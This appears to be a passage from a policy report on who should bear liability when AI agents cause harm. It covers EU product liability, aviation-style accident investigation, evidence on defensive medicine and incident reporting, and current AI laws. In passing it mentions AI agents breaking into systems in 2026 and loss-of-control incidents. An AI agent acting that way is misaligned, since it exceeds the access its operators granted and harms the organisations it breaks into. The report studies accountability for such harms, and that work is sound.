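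Punishing the user makes sense, because the agent can't hire anybody until a user supplies a payment card or a login. The case for punishing the people hired is weaker. In one advertisement that Krook quotes, an agent asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club. A courier asked to carry a sealed parcel on similar terms can refuse, but has little information to go on. The limit to common knowledge might spare the courier from punishment, though it isn't obvious what everyone is supposed to know about agents.

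### Continuing control as a ground of liability

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) brings AI under strict liability. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

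Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability for an injury merely because the lift had adjusted its own settings. The executive who missed his meeting would get no compensation, however, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss.

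Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale, because they no longer controlled it. The directive keeps this defence except for certain defects "within the manufacturer's control", including software defects and a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe. The European Union counts something as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes or approves a change to the product, or can still supply updates.

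Suppose a company sells an agent that reminds elderly people to take their medicine, and a later update makes it double a dose. The company can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when it was sold. It can also be liable for failing to issue an update needed to keep the agent safe. It has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the agent was under the company's control, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

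Control in this sense only partly overlaps with the ability to withhold or retract an affordance. An update can often remove an agent's power to send email, but it can't cancel a password that a customer has issued. The European Union also does not treat a manufacturer as consenting to a connection merely because it made the connection technically possible or failed to forbid it. The rule on connected services doesn't cover internet access providers, although they can cut an agent off. This fits the earlier judgement that nobody would blame the wholesaler's provider.

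Making companies liable for what they control could encourage them to give up control. A developer that hosts its model can keep changing it, so it is liable for defects that arise later. A developer that sells a downloadable copy and keeps no means of updating it has a better chance of using the old defence that the defect arose after the sale. The law doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. In these cases, the law may favour releasing software in a way that nobody can reverse.

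The incentive has limits, because a developer is still liable for defects that were present at the start. The product liability directive provides compensation when missing security updates cause harm, but it creates no duty to supply updates. Manufacturers' duties to provide security updates come from another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, describes the two laws as complementary. A company that falls under both can't simply stop supporting its product.

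The directive does not cover much of what happens in this report's examples. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and not for data they use professionally, so neither the equipment manufacturer nor Hugging Face could claim for its records. The directive also holds liable the makers and sellers of products. The wholesaler's manager is neither, so a claim over her decision to connect the agent would depend on other national law.

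### How blame can hide control points

The opposite worry is that once people find someone to blame, they stop looking for what else could have prevented the harm. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against "root cause seduction". Investigators who assume that an accident has one root cause usually settle on an operator's mistake or a technical fault, and miss the management decisions behind it. They fix the symptom, and the same accident happens again. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents in organisations, thought that responses such as "blame and train" may do little for safety while relieving people's anxiety, because someone appears to be acting.

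The course teaches a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she says the best accident models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. She treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation sets limits for the level below and needs feedback on whether those limits are working. After an accident, investigators ask what people at each level were supposed to prevent, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

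In the wholesaler's case, an investigator interested in blame might stop at the manager who approved the connection. An investigator using Leveson's method would also ask why she didn't consider what else the agent could reach. Perhaps the approval form covered only cost, because the head of IT had written it for ordinary software. Perhaps the head of IT didn't know that the developer had allowed the agent to submit web forms by default. Each answer identifies another point at which somebody could have withheld a power from the agent, and changing the approval form would still protect the company after this manager has left.

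An investigation using this method may find twenty contributing factors without showing which to fix first. A company may also welcome a finding that everybody contributed if it means nobody has to pay. Asking Calabresi's question about the cheapest precaution would at least rank the factors.

Aviation separates accident investigation from the assignment of blame. *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard set by the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization, makes preventing future accidents the sole objective of an investigation. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from the investigation.

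ICAO defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and adds that identifying one doesn't imply fault. Asking who could have refused an AI agent its access is similar to looking for a contributing factor. Investigators must keep witness statements and similar records from being used for anything but investigations, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to investigations. ICAO's reason is that people may otherwise stop talking openly to investigators.

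Airlines are still liable for accidents. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, they compensate passengers for death or injury on international flights without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit. When families can get compensation without showing that a pilot was careless, less depends on whether investigators find him careless. Strict liability can therefore preserve much of the financial incentive that the objection relies on while reducing the need for blame.

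This approach would be harder to copy for AI when an agent has broken into something. Under Annex 13, investigators who suspect unlawful interference with a flight must inform the security authorities. The developer may see a break-in by an AI agent as an accident while the victim sees it as a crime, and Hugging Face did go to law enforcement. A promise of confidentiality from the developer's investigators wouldn't bind the police.

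### Evidence from hospitals, roads and air traffic control

Some of the best evidence on liability comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty patients treated there can't sue over negligent care, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, and closures of base hospitals that changed where patients went, to find suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits lowers inpatient spending by 5 per cent with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study.

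This supports part of the objection, since the threat of a lawsuit changed how much care doctors provided. But the study detected no benefit from the extra care. The result also can't show what would happen without any accountability, because military doctors who can't be sued still have superiors and reputations.

Liability can also lead doctors to do less. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes a separate study of childbirth, in which the same two economists found that doctors with immunity performed about 4 per cent more caesarean sections over ten years. Gruber attributes this to doctors treating patients less when they fear blame for something they did. A company that fears lawsuits over its agent's actions may likewise grant the agent fewer powers, whereas a hospital that fears lawsuits over a missed diagnosis may grant its agent more.

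An approval prompt might be the AI equivalent of an unnecessary blood test. It lets a company say that the user agreed, but users may approve much that they should refuse, as Yan's participants did. The European Union anticipated a similar problem when it stated that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

There is evidence from road traffic that liability can save lives. In a 2004 study comparing American states from 1970 to 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that no-fault insurance laws, which limit drivers' liability to one another, raised traffic deaths by several per cent. Liability seems to have done more good on the roads than in medicine. This may be because drivers can easily slow down and doing so plainly prevents crashes, while a doctor who orders another scan has much less reason to think it will help.

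On the other hand, people can report much more when their reports are confidential and they don't fear punishment. Danish air traffic controllers once risked penalties for reporting their own mistakes. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected those who reported incidents, though not in cases such as accidents or sabotage. According to Peter Nørbjerg's 2003 account, reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it. The number of incidents can't have risen sixtyfold in that time, so controllers must have been keeping most incidents to themselves or not thinking them worth reporting. The figures don't show how many accidents the extra reports prevented, and many of the reports may have been trivial.

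These findings suggest imposing liability where the liable party knows an effective precaution, and protecting reports where nobody yet knows what went wrong, as is often the case with AI agents in 2026. But protecting an engineer who reports a mistake doesn't require protecting her employer.

### What current AI rules do

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It is mainly a disclosure law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a standard for their safeguards.

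Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injuries from the break-ins of 2026, so they wouldn't qualify as a loss of control, although they might qualify as another kind of incident.

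The reports are only partly confidential. The public can't obtain them through records requests, but legislators and the governor can see them, perhaps with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 a state office will publish a report on the incidents it hears about. The attorney general, who enforces the law's civil penalties, may also handle and share incident reports (California Legislature). An aviation investigator would be uneasy about that, because a developer may worry that what it writes will help the state sue it, even though the penalty for failing to report should encourage candour.

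Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. An auditor might find that a supposedly isolated test environment has an open internet connection. That finding would help whoever can close the connection, but an audit gives somebody a new power to refuse a release only if a bad result can block it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. An investigation can end in an order that restricts a company, though by itself it neither assigns fault nor withdraws any powers. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Companies often accept such orders without admitting fault, so the FTC can restrict what a company does without settling whether it is to blame.

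The EU's AI Act combines blame with control. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for failing to comply. Stix and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess and reduce.

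| Measure | Does it assign fault? | Does it let anyone withhold or retract a power? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only for breaking the law's own duties, such as reporting | No, but a report may alert someone who can |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | An audit may supply evidence of it | Only if a bad audit can block a release |
| FTC investigation | Not by itself | Possibly, through a later order |
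| EU AI Act | Yes, through fines for intent or negligence | Yes, through restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU product liability directive | No, it requires payment without fault | No, but it gives companies a reason to use the control they have |

The Commission can order a recall of a model, but a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The Commission can still fine the provider for a negligent breach of the rules.
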